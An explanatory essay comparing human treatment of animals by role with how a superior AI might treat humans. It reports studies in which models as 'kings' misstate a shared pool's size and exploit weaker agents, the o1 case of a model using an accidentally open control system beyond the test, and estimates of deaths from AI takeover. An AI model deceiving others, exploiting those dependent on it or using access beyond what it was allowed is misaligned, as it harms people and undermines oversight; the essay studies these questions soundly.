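People keep rabbits for an unusually wide range of purposes, and in the United States the owner's purpose determines which rules apply, even to rabbits from the same litter. The Animal Welfare Act covers a rabbit in a laboratory, but the rules under the Act class rabbits kept solely for meat or fur as farm animals, which the Act excludes. The Department of Agriculture doesn't apply the federal humane slaughter law to rabbits either.

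In Australia, rabbits are also invaders. A settler released wild English rabbits in Victoria in 1859, and their descendants spread across most of the continent, eating crops and pasture. In 1950 government scientists released the myxoma virus, which killed most of the wild rabbits it reached. The disease it causes, myxomatosis, is slow and painful.

Being a pet gives an Australian rabbit only partial protection from the campaign against wild ones. Pet rabbits can catch myxomatosis too, and Australian owners, unlike European ones, can't vaccinate against it because the authorities fear that a live vaccine could spread and make wild rabbits immune. They do allow a vaccine against calicivirus, another disease that the government has spread to kill wild rabbits. Queensland bans pet rabbits, although a magician can get a permit to keep one for performances.

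### Dogs in South Korea

South Koreans have kept some dogs as companions and farmed others for meat. For decades, the three summer days that Koreans consider the hottest were among the busiest for dog meat restaurants, because diners believed the meat gave them stamina, according to AsiaOne's *In South Korea, some savour last season of legal dog meat* (2026). The law counted dogs as livestock for farming but left them out of the rules on slaughterhouses.

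Fewer Koreans ate dog meat as younger people began keeping dogs as pets, according to The Straits Times' *Where are they?* (2026). In January 2024 the National Assembly voted unanimously to end the dog meat trade. From 7 February 2027, killing a dog for food could bring up to three years in prison, and breeding or selling one for food could bring up to two.

The farms have closed faster than the government expected. Ko (2026), in *87% of dog meat farms closed ahead of February ban*, reports that 198 of the 1,537 registered farms were still open in September 2026. They held about 7,600 dogs, down from 468,000 two years earlier. Farmers who let their dogs breed face immediate closure.

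Very few of the other dogs became pets. 報新聞's *南韓狗肉禁令倒數 87%養殖場關閉 97%狗被賣出而非獲救* (2026) cites an analysis of government data on about 394,000 dogs from closed farms. Farmers sold about 97% of them for slaughter or to other dealers. People adopted 623, or roughly one in 630, and public shelters took 498.

The payments help explain this. A farmer who closed in the first six months received 600,000 won (about $400) per dog, and one who waits until the last period gets 225,000. An average farm had about 300 dogs, so closing early was worth an extra 112 million won. Local governments pay only after checking that no dogs are left, and selling the dogs for meat was a quick way to empty the cages. In mid-2025, so many farmers sold at once that the price of a dog fell to 50,000 to 80,000 won. The government says the dogs are private property, so it can't seize or buy them unless their owners agree to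 give them up.

South Korea's dog meat ban will protect dogs in future, mostly by ending their breeding for meat. It did little for the dogs already on the farms, and it could harm other animals. Teo (2026) reports in *South Korea’s dog meat restaurants face their final ‘dog days’* that some restaurants now offer black goat stew instead, with limited success so far.

### Cats in New Zealand

New Zealanders are fond of cats, but in November 2025 the government added feral cats to its Predator Free 2050 plan. Cats kill many native animals. 杨 (2026), in *举全国之力杀猫，猫怎么成了新西兰公敌？*, describes a cat that killed 102 short-tailed bats in a week in 2010, and says feral cats have directly caused the extinction of at least six native species.

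The government defines a feral cat as one that lives entirely without human help, so the plan exempts pets. Strays are harder to classify because they have no owner but eat food that people put out. According to 杨, Auckland has a stricter rule and treats any cat as feral if it has no microchip and nobody can prove they own it. A lost pet without a chip could therefore be treated as feral.

The New Zealand government is funding the removal of feral cats and making it easier to trap them. Its *New investment to boost Otago predator control* (2026) announced $3.9 million for projects near Dunedin to remove feral cats, stoats and possums. The Otago Daily Times' *Permit system for feral cat trapping to be rolled out* (2026) describes online permits for trapping cats on conservation land. A hunting competition in North Canterbury, which children also enter, has had a feral cat category since 2023,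 and its hunters killed 441 cats in 2026.

Even so, some people object to killing cats. ישראלי (2026), in *סופו של "תשע נשמות*, reports on a feral cat nicknamed "Nine Lives" that had killed dozens of rare ducks. Hunters shot it after chasing it for almost three years. Some people celebrated, while others protested at the way it died.

### Horses after the tractor

A mouse that escapes from its cage becomes a nuisance, but an animal can also lose its role just because people find something better. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that American farms had a record 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918. The table compares the later decline, using figures from *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007), with Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of the share of farm pulling power that came from tractors.

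| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 97% |

The number of horses fell mainly because farmers stopped breeding them. Olmstead and Rhode compare what a grown horse sold for with what it cost to raise:

*q* = price of a grown horse / cost of rearing one.

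When *q*, the ratio of a horse's price to the cost of raising one, is below 1, it's cheaper to buy a horse than to raise one. Economists use a similar ratio, Tobin's *q*, to study investment in factories. Olmstead and Rhode found that a lasting 10% fall in the horse ratio reduced the number of foals per horse by about 7–9%. By 1931 breeders were producing only half the foals needed to keep the number of horses steady.

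Many of the horses already alive grew old on the farm. The average age of farm horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) shows that slaughter was rare at first and became common later. In 1940, federally inspected plants killed 19,000 horses and mules, equal to 6% of that year's decline in the number on farms. In 1956 they killed 185,000, equal to 49% of the decline. Most of the meat became dog and cat food.

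The percentages probably overstate the share of departing horses that were slaughtered. Csorba compared the number slaughtered with the net fall in the horse population, but farmers were still breeding some foals, so more horses must have died or left than the net fall shows. Plants without federal inspection may have killed other horses not included in the count, which would raise the true share.

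Olmstead and Rhode think that many farmers kept old horses because they were attached to them. Farmers may also have kept them because early tractors couldn't do every job and the pet food industry was still growing. But attachment probably mattered. Even in 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that worked horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year, which can hardly have paid for the feed. Horses did better than hens by the rough test of what happens when an animal is no longer useful. But affection for the horses they had gave farmers little reason to breed more.

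Replacing horses also freed a great deal of land. Horses and mules ate the crops from about 93 million acres in 1915 but from only 5 million in 1960. A superior AI that no longer needed human labour might likewise consider what else it could do with the land people use.

### Why horse numbers recovered

The number of horses in the United States has risen since about 1960 because people wanted to ride for pleasure, though it's hard to say by how much. Kilby cites an estimate of 9.2 million for 2003 from the American Horse Council, a lobbying group that benefits from a large number. The Department of Agriculture had counted 5.3 million in 1999, and the council's own 2023 study found fewer than 7 million. All three figures are well above the 1960 count, though that count missed many riding horses kept away from farms. The country had about one horse or mule for every four people in 1915 and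 has roughly one horse for every 50 today.

Mules had done much the same work as horses, and tractors replaced both, but mule numbers didn't recover. They fell from nearly 6 million in 1925 to 28,000 in 2007, according to *6 Million Mules* (Klinkenborg, 2017). Horses already had a second role in riding and racing, while most mules had only pulled ploughs and wagons.

Wild horses changed roles too. Until the 1960s, people could catch them to sell for pet food or shoot them to save grass for cattle. A 1971 law made the federal government responsible for those on its land. By 2006 the government was keeping about 26,000 in holding facilities, at roughly $770 each per year. Congress had already allowed unrestricted sales of horses that nobody would adopt, partly to avoid paying to keep them for life.

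### The comparison with human workers

The economist Wassily Leontief used horses to warn that machines could replace human workers. He pointed out in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) that rising productivity can be a misleading sign of job security. Suppose a district harvests 1,000 tons of grain a year with 100 horses, then buys tractors and gets the same harvest with 10 horses. Output per horse has risen from 10 tons to 100, although the horses are doing less of the work. Output per worker could rise in the same way while people lose their jobs.

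In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee note that the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as railways replaced stagecoaches. Trains took over long journeys but brought more goods that horses had to haul to and from stations. Cars, trucks and tractors later took over that work too. Sixty years of growth had been a poor guide to what would happen once machines could do nearly everything horses did.

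Some economists reply with comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worthwhile to give work to someone who is worse at every task. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues argued in 2015 that this principle should leave most workers with something useful to do even if machines became much more capable. But a worker also has to earn enough to live on. If a horse does $80 worth of ploughing a year but costs $100 to keep, its owner loses money by keeping it. Tractors made horses and their feed cheaper, which delayed the horses' replacement, but most horses eventually cost more to keep than their work was worth.

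The standard reply to comparing workers to horses is that horses owned nothing, could not vote and could not retrain. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote in 2015 that Leontief missed important differences of this kind, but he had written in 1979 that "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and that in a democracy they can vote. He wanted people to use that power to get shorter working weeks and income support.

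Ownership is probably the most useful of these differences. A person who owns shares in the machines can live on the profits without a job. But in most societies the poorer half of the population owns almost nothing, so Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest spreading ownership more widely. Their model is Alaska, which pays nearly every resident a share of its oil income ($1,884 in 2014). They add that people can revolt if voting fails.

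Retraining is a weaker protection, because it only helps if people can do other work better or more cheaply than machines. Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected humans to keep such advantages for at least a decade, which has now passed. They put more trust in jobs where customers want a human, such as coaching or the theatre. Horses found a similar niche in riding, but the number used for riding is only about a quarter of the total horse population in 1918.

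### How much depends on role

Nobody has measured how much of the variation in people's treatment of animals depends on the animal's role. *Some animals are more equal than others* (Bradley, Mennie and colleagues, 2020) introduced a questionnaire that asks about species and purpose separately, and tested it on 483 people. *Man's best friends* (Higgs, Bipin and Cassaday, 2020) used the same questionnaire and found that both affected 317 people's views on using animals. The participants were more concerned about dogs and dolphins than about chimpanzees, although chimpanzees are much closer relatives of humans. These studies measured opinions, which may not match behaviour. For example, Koreans who love dogs adopted very few of the dogs from the farms.

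People's behavior suggests that role explains most of the difference in how they treat animals of the same species. People may take a pet rabbit to the vet but deliberately spread a virus among rabbits they consider pests, and this difference is about as large as the one between how they treat dogs and rats. Role probably also explains much of the difference in treatment between species, since most pigs have one role and most dogs have another.

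Species still affects which roles an animal can have. Hardly anyone wants a tick as a pet, and mice are too small to pull a plough. Species also affects how people treat an animal in a given role. Britain gives research dogs more legal protection than research mice, and New Zealand put stoats on its eradication list nine years before feral cats.

Part of this species effect comes from the roles of other animals of the same species. Koreans who kept dogs as pets came to object to eating any dog. When the American grocery chain Whole Foods began selling rabbit meat in 2014, rabbit owners protested outside its shops, and the chain stopped selling it the next year. Chickens have benefited little from this effect, perhaps because few voters have kept one as a pet. If a superior AI grew fond of a few people, its affection might extend to the rest, as pet owners' affection did to other dogs and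 rabbits.

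## How current AI models rank animals and treat weaker agents

People often assume in their writing that a dog is a companion and a pig is food. Rise for Animals suspects that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, pick up such attitudes from the text they are trained on, and researchers have begun to test this. Models do not yet control the lives of many animals, so the evidence comes from questionnaires, simulated jobs and games.

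### Answers to questions about animals

In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues asked 17 models whether each of 1,003 statements, such as "My new boots are made from genuine buffalo hide", was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average the models called 86% speciesist but only 34% wrong. They condemned fur most often (49%), then hunting (38%), leather (30%) and meat (28%), which is close to the usual Western view of these practices. Newer models were not consistently stricter. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet condemned 30% of the statements, and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, condemned 19%.

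Nobody asked people to judge the same statements, but most people eat meat and wear leather, so 34% may well be harsher than a typical person's verdict. On a standard speciesism questionnaire, where 7 is the most speciesist score, seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, while American adults had averaged about 3.6. But the questionnaire was probably in the models' training data, so they may have recognised which answers look good.

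Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues looked instead for advice that could lead to harm, in *What do large language models say about animals?* (2025). They gave models about 1,850 Reddit post titles and 2,500 questions that combined 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. Other models then judged whether each answer was likely to increase or reduce harm to animals. The results varied by model, kind of animal and situation.

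Speciesist bias in AI is older than today's chatbots. In 2022 Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues described it in image collections, word embeddings and early language models. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) found that later GPT models still did not reject speciesist practices, although a prompt arguing against speciesism helped somewhat.

### Whether models spare animals when they act

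A model may disapprove of cruelty in a questionnaire but ignore it while doing a job. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) put nine models in charge of simulated tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used 2 units of fuel. The tractors carried enough fuel to finish the harvest without hitting anything.

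One briefing told the models that their team would be scored on crops, teamwork and morality, without mentioning animals. The other left out morality. The table shows how often eight of the models chose to drive over an animal.

| Model | Morality scored | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
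| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

All the models steered around nearly every rock, which would have damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls. In its reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 called a pig "a living creature" under the first briefing and "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free" under the second. Some models behaved like the farmer who gives no weight to the animals in a field. They drove over animals even when the detour used no extra fuel.

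Small changes in the instructions or settings had large effects. When Brazilek and colleagues deleted four bullet points about driving from the morality briefing, Gemini's rate fell from 39% to about 4%. When they turned off Haiku's step-by-step reasoning, its rate rose from 4.5% to 94.3%. The amount of fuel needed for a detour also mattered for at least some models. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of the animals when a detour used 1 unit of fuel and 39% when it used 8.

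The briefings told the models to treat the shift as real, but some models noticed that it looked like a game. People also run over animals in video games without wishing to hurt real ones. No human drivers took the test.

In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on something more like work that models already do, by having them book outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. Picking at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time, and no model did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 each avoided it 19% of the time.

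Random choice is a poor baseline here, because the researchers designed each request so that the harmful outing matched it best. A human travel agent might also book a bullfight for someone who wants an authentic spectacle in Seville. The effect of the instructions is more informative. When the models worked for a fictional company that valued "the people, animals, and places" its trips affected, they avoided exploitation 17 to 77 percentage points more often. As in the tractor test, most of the models seem to have learned some concern for animals, but they rarely act on it unless their instructions mention it.

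### Species, role or mental capacity

Models usually favor humans over other animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues gave models a scenario with two sinking boats, only one of which could be rescued. Seven models nearly always chose to save one human over 100 dogs or 100 pigs. American adults had shown a weaker preference for humans, and children aged five to nine a much weaker one.

The result changed when the question stated how capable each individual was. In another dilemma, a human and a chimpanzee were dying and there was medicine for only one. American adults favoured the human in every version. All seven models were indifferent when the two had equal cognitive capacity. When the chimpanzee had more, five models favoured it and two stayed neutral.

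Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models may favour humans mainly because they assume that humans have more capable minds. But stating mental capacities in the question encourages a model to use them, and nobody has checked whether models would rely just as readily on an irrelevant trait given equal prominence.

I think this is the most worrying result for humans, even though it means the models are less speciesist. An AI that had learned to put humans first would keep doing so however capable AI became, but one that had learned to put the more capable mind first would rank a superior AI above every human. However, the dilemma is only about whom to rescue, and someone who would save a surgeon before a toddler may still think it wrong to exploit toddlers.

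Mental capacity cannot explain why models treat pigs differently from dogs. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating animals. The models went along with an average of 59% of the phrases about pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins.

In the tractor test, however, all nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points, and all hit boars more often than pigs. Pigs are domesticated boars, so the animals' role seems to explain the difference. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were protecting the farmer's property, although no model gave that reason in its messages to the other driver. Role would reconcile the two findings, because people keep pigs to kill them for food, and running one over with a tractor wastes it. The models may also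 have treated some of the wild animals, such as mice, as pests.

The models' bookings tracked how controversial an activity was more closely than which species it involved. They avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando 1% of the time. Across the 13 scenarios, models were more likely to avoid an activity if a larger share of the public discussion about it concerned animal welfare (a rank correlation of 0.58). The estimate is rough because there were so few scenarios, but the pattern is what one would expect of systems that learned their ranking from human writing.

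### The Shepherd Test

None of these tests measures how an AI treats beings that it controls for a long time. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, propose one that would, the Shepherd Test, modelled on how humans treat animals. It has four dimensions:

1. Care: the AI protects, teaches or helps weaker agents.
2. Control: it steers their behaviour towards its own goals.
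3. Instrumental use: it uses them for its own long-term interests, even at the cost of their existence.
4. Justification: it can give moral reasons for what it does.

The formal score has four parts too, each between 0 and 1, but they are not quite the same four:

*B* = (*I*, *C*, *K*, *P*),

where *I* is how far the AI uses the weaker agents, *C* is its control over them, *K* is care that brings it no direct benefit, and *P* is the priority it gives to its own survival. Justification has dropped out and self-preservation has replaced it. To pass, an AI must reach a threshold on every part. The thresholds for use, control and self-preservation are far above 0.5, while the one for care lies between two limits that the proposal leaves unspecified. Bouneffouf and colleagues call this "bounded care".

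A system therefore passes by showing strong control, heavy use and moderate care of weaker agents. An AI that scored 1 for care and 0.1 for use would fail. A dairy farmer who calls the vet and later sends the cows to slaughter would probably pass, while the volunteers who carry toads across British roads would not.

The rule makes some sense as a warning. Bouneffouf and colleagues describe the behaviour as a "potentially dangerous" threshold of intelligence. On that reading, an AI that passes has started to treat others as humans treat animals. But they also write that an AI that passes would avoid domesticating humans, and they suggest certifying systems as "Shepherd-compliant", though the formula supports neither idea.

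Bouneffouf and colleagues propose the Shepherd Test and sketch a trial in which a household robot manages a cleaning robot, a faulty toy robot and a simulated pet. They did not run the trial, and no later study appears to have done so.

### Models with power over other agents

Researchers have run simpler experiments in which one model has power over others. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled after each round, up to the original $120. In the equal version, each copy could take at most $30 a round. In another, one copy was a "king" that moved last and could take everything left.

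Across eleven models, adding a king reduced the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds by an average of 73%, and by 87% when the king could also announce a false figure for the pool's size. Kings from six of the models misstated the size in 108 of 115 rounds, mostly understating it, which would lead the others to take less. Ignorance was not the main problem. GPT-4o mini, for example, always answered correctly when asked how much an agent could sustainably take, yet as king it emptied the pool almost at once.

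The models differed greatly. With GPT-4o as king, the pool survived in all five runs. GPT-4o took an average of $17.40 in the first round, while GPT-4o mini took $72.60. In an earlier experiment, 19 human kings took an average of $18.16. Comparing the models with these humans favors the models, because the humans played only one round and had no future income to protect.

Newer models behaved selfishly in a different game. In *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026), 30 copies of GPT-6 Luna could form groups to share a fixed cost of 1 per round. Each group's leader could take 0.4 per round from any member. Members who lost money this way had to leave at the next opportunity, five rounds later.

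A departure costs the leader something, because fewer members then share the fixed cost. In a group of *m*, counting the leader, each departure raises the leader's own share by

1/(*m* − 1) − 1/*m* = 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)).

That is 0.17 per round in a group of three but 0.01 in a group of ten. Each member matters less to the leader as the group grows, as one hen matters little to a farmer with 200,000. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that the threat of losing a member should restrain a leader in groups of up to seven, if nobody replaces those who leave.

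Members often found new groups, and leaders could replace the members they lost. After the opening period, leaders took money from members 42% of the time in games where everyone started alone and 53% of the time in games where everyone started under one leader. In the second kind of game, members were collectively worse off than if they had stayed independent.

The larger model GPT-6 Sol then reconsidered 1,988 of the leaders' decisions. It chose to exploit additional members in 42% of them, compared with 32% for Luna. Where only Sol chose to exploit more members, its explanations mostly stressed that members who left could be replaced, while Luna's stressed what would be lost if they left. In this game, being useful protected weaker members only while they were hard to replace.

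These are games about points, and their rules reward taking them. The weaker agents were as intelligent as their rulers, and in the second game they could leave. The results show that many models will exploit an advantage when a game offers one, but they do not show how the models would treat people who depended on them.

### Teaching models to care

Animals have a small place in the guidelines AI companies publish for their models' behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, includes the welfare of non-human beings among many things to weigh, without ranking it against the others. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec used the choice between adopting a dog and buying one from a breeder as an example of a question to answer without preaching. Such guidance may partly explain why models recognise speciesism but seldom condemn it.

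The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions risks to non-human welfare, and Brazilek and colleagues present their booking test as a way to measure them. But the code lists these risks only as an example, not among the four that developers of the most powerful models are expected to assess in every case.

Companies could also change the text they train models on. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model on about 2,700 artificial documents that linked being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, while a version trained on questions and answers scored 40%. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), another study of a small model, reports that the wording of such documents also matters.

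The documents never mentioned humans, yet in a related experiment, a model trained this way also scored higher on a 15-question test of compassion towards people than one trained on documents about urban density. This is the best evidence so far that concern for animals can carry over to humans, but it comes from one small model, and the documents may only have taught it to play a kind assistant.

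Concern does not seem to spread as easily in the other direction, from people to animals. Companies have trained their models hard to avoid harming people, yet most of those models still drove over the pig when nobody mentioned morality. If a superior AI saw humans as humans see pigs, training it to treat its equals well might do little to protect humans.

Even the gains for animals were easily lost. After 5,000 more training examples unrelated to animals, the model trained on the documents scored 52%, the same as the one trained on questions and answers.

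## How humans beside AI would differ from animals beside humans

Humans may be able to train a superior AI, own the facilities it runs in and offer to move out of its way, at least at first. Pigs can do none of this with farmers, so forecasts based on animals could be too gloomy. But some differences count against humans. For example, humans could build a second AI that might take over from the first, which may give the first a reason to act against them that farmers don't have with pigs.

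### Talking to ants

People who expect a superior AI to ignore or kill humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) argues that this is because people can't tell ants what they want, and an ant may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. She rejects the usual explanation that ants are too weak to have anything worth trading for. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, carry glue into cracks, check walls for smoke or stay out of kitchens, and people can't get most of this by force.

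Grace estimates what ant labour would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace raises the daily wage to $5 because foraging ants normally collect more than they eat. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass. A colony that strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. At $35 an hour, $5 buys less than nine minutes of a human cleaner's time. The comparison is rough because the colony that strips a bandicoot may have far more or far fewer than a million ants.

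Honeyguides are evidence for Grace's explanation. These African birds lead people to wild bees' nests, where the people take the honey and the birds eat the wax. Honey hunters in northern Mozambique summon them with a trill and a grunt. In 2016, Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues found that this call roughly tripled the hunters' chance of finding a nest, compared with other sounds.

But the birds don't always get a fair share. Hadza hunters in Tanzania often burn or bury the wax, which keeps the bird hungry and willing to guide them again. In many places where people can buy sugar or keep bees in hives, honey-hunting with the birds has died out. Communication makes trade possible, but the other side may still give little in return or stop trading.

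Grace similarly concedes that ants can do things humans can't, while AI will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point. People could then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people. But someone with no useful skills can still agree to move, which may take the AI fewer resources than a fight. That helps only if people have somewhere else to go.

### Whether trade would protect people

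In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares replied to Grace that a capable enough AI would stop trading with people once "it can rearrange your atoms into an even better trading partner". Cows survive partly because nobody can yet turn their atoms into something more useful.

Economists usually answer with comparative advantage, the principle that trade can be worthwhile even with a less capable partner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), works through an example in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). The table shows how many hours of work two imaginary countries need.

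| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| 30 of each, if Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is better at both jobs and still saves an hour by trading. But the only alternative to trade in the example is leaving each other alone. A selfish Freedonia would take over Sylvania's fields instead if that saved it two hours.

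An AI that cared only about its own output would therefore keep trading with people, rather than take what they have, only if

*T* > *R* − *K*,

where *T* is its yearly gain from the trade, *R* is what it would gain each year by using people's land and energy itself, and *K* is the yearly cost of seizing them. Early on, people would run the power plants and chip factories, so *T* and *K* would both be high. Robots that could do this work would lower both. Trade looks like good protection during a transition and poor protection after it.

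People might also keep trading with AI but earn too little to live on, just as most horses' work came to be worth less than their upkeep. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not what anyone gets paid. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* offers a more hopeful view, predicting that radiologists will keep the work that needs judgement because the computing power an AI would need for it could diagnose thousands of other scans. But if an AI can do the same work, no employer has to pay a radiologist more than the computing power costs. If that cost fell to a dollar a day, the radiologist's pay would too.

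### Humans build the AI

People choose what AI models learn from, which answers earn a reward and which models to release, whereas gorillas had no say in how humans evolved. This is probably the most hopeful difference, because an AI that wanted people to do well would not need a use for them in order to treat them well. Soares agrees that such an AI would spare people, just as people who like horses still keep them. But he thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

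His doubt is about how training works. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's answers score well, rather than writing motives into it, and different motives can produce the same answers. A model whose motive was to help people would behave like one whose motive was to get high scores, until the second found another way to get them. Dog breeders had a similar problem when they selected for flat faces and produced dogs with blocked airways as well.

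Yudkowsky gives an example from 2024, when OpenAI was testing a model called o1 on computer security puzzles. In one puzzle, the model had to break into a program to read a secret text, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a control system that OpenAI had accidentally left open, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the secret. OpenAI had rewarded the model for correct answers, and Yudkowsky argues that this also taught it not to give up. The example shows that training can produce habits nobody chose, although persistence with a puzzle isn't hostility to people.

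On the other hand, many people are kind to other species even though humans evolved by natural selection, without anyone designing them to be kind. AI developers are at least trying to make AI kind to humans. Their influence may fade with further training, as it did in the small model that lost most of its extra compassion. It could also end once AIs train their own successors, and humans would then have about as much influence over AI as gorillas have over humans.

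### No appetite and no babies

People kill land animals mostly because they like to eat them. An AI has no use for meat, so the "human farming" that Rise for Animals fears would need another purpose, such as labour, data or experiments. An AI might be able to use something other than people for each of these, and people are expensive to keep.

People's tenderness towards cute animals probably comes from the care that human infants need. An AI has no infants, so it would not inherit this tenderness by descent. Without appetite or tenderness, it might regard people as a farmer regards the beetles in a field. People would then have less reason to fear being farmed like hens and more reason to fear being wiped out, as the Rocky Mountain locust was.

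AI might still acquire such feelings from human writing, which includes pork recipes as well as stories about beloved dogs. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Soares's post that the preferences of AIs will probably be messy, and that there are many ways a mind could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. Soares answered that an AI that cared about something roughly like humans might replace them with a version it liked better, as humans did when they bred wolves into bulldogs. Unlike wolves, people could object to being replaced, but that would help only if the AI cared about their objection.

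### A sentient AI's view of humanity

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) considers what a sentient superior AI might believe it owes people. The paper proposes eight principles, with a confidence rating for each. The last column of the table compares these principles with how humans treat animals.

| Principle | Van Belle's confidence | Human practice |
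|---|---|---|
| Treat weaker beings as you hope a stronger one will treat you | High | Hard to test, since humans have had no stronger species to worry about |
| More sentient beings are more moral | Low | Humans protect whales and also run factory farms |
| More sentient beings draw finer moral distinctions | High | Owners know their pets as individuals, but egg farmers can't know each hen |
| Highly sentient beings differ more in their morals | High | People range from vegans to bullfighters |
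| Preserve other species in case they have something irreplaceable | High | Nature reserves do this on small budgets |
| If unsure whether a being is sentient, protect it | High | Europe did this for squid, at little cost |
| Favour your own family, including your makers | Low | No animal made humans |
| Give fewer rights to less sentient beings | High | Common, but pigs get less than dogs |

Van Belle says that no empirical evidence supports the list and that the confidence levels are subjective. The principles also describe what an AI might believe, and beliefs often have little effect on practice, as happened when Britain recognised that crabs are sentient.

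Van Belle calls the first principle "recurprocity", a blend of recursion and reciprocity. An AI would treat people well in the hope that its own successor would do the same for it. That makes sense only if the successor is likely to notice and copy the example. Christiano offers a different reason for an AI to be cautious. Surviving humans could create simulated AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. A real AI might spare people in case it was in such a test, whereas few egg farmers have a similar worry about how they treat their hens.

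The last principle is the most worrying for humans. Van Belle calls it speciesism, although it ranks beings by sentience rather than species. Following it, a superior AI that was also more sentient than people would put itself first. Some current models reason similarly about a human and a more capable chimpanzee.

The paper also includes a sample scorecard rating how well humans have helped bring about sentient AI. Investment gets the highest mark, while data quality, thinking about coexistence and the aims of AI systems all get negative marks. Van Belle doubts that an AI would feel it owed its makers anything, so it is unclear why it would reward the investment. People may have more to offer through bodily experience, such as heartbreak or enjoying a meal. Van Belle recommends humility about this, because some people value pigs mainly for the taste of their flesh.

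### What it would cost to spare people

Farming takes up so much land that leaving wild animals alone would have cost people a great deal. Sparing humans could be far cheaper for an AI that could build in space. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it could leave a gap for the Earth. The planet receives this fraction of the Sun's light:

(*r* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where *r* is the Earth's radius and *d* is its distance from the Sun. That is less than a billionth. Yudkowsky compares it to $77 out of the $170 billion that the businessman Bernard Arnault owned. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but being rich gives him no reason to do so.

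Christiano accepts that an AI would have to want to spare people, but argues that even a very slight desire would be enough. He guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. A trillionth of world output is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they hardly care about. Governments spend a share of world output on biodiversity that is roughly 1.5 million times the share of the sun's light that reaches Earth.

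Wildlife has declined despite that spending, because sparing it costs much more than people will pay. An equally slight concern from AI might be enough to save humans if sparing them really required so few resources. Of the differences that favour humans, this one has the clearest numbers to support it.

Those numbers apply to a late stage, though. Until an AI could build in space, nearly all its resources would be on Earth. Christiano expects that keeping the planet livable would slow the AI's expansion by about a month rather than a year. He considers a climate ruined by rapid industrial growth a more plausible danger than a blocked Sun. Soares adds that living things contain energy worth burning, about ten times what the same ground receives from the Sun in a day. By that figure, which he gives from memory, burning all living things would save the AI about ten days of waiting for sunlight.

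In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates how likely AIs that had seized power would be to keep people alive. He gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to do so and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that the motive exists and works. After adding other dangers, he expects about half of all people to die if such AIs take over, with a 25% chance of extinction. A reader who replied put the chance that AIs would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%, and neither had any data to settle the question.

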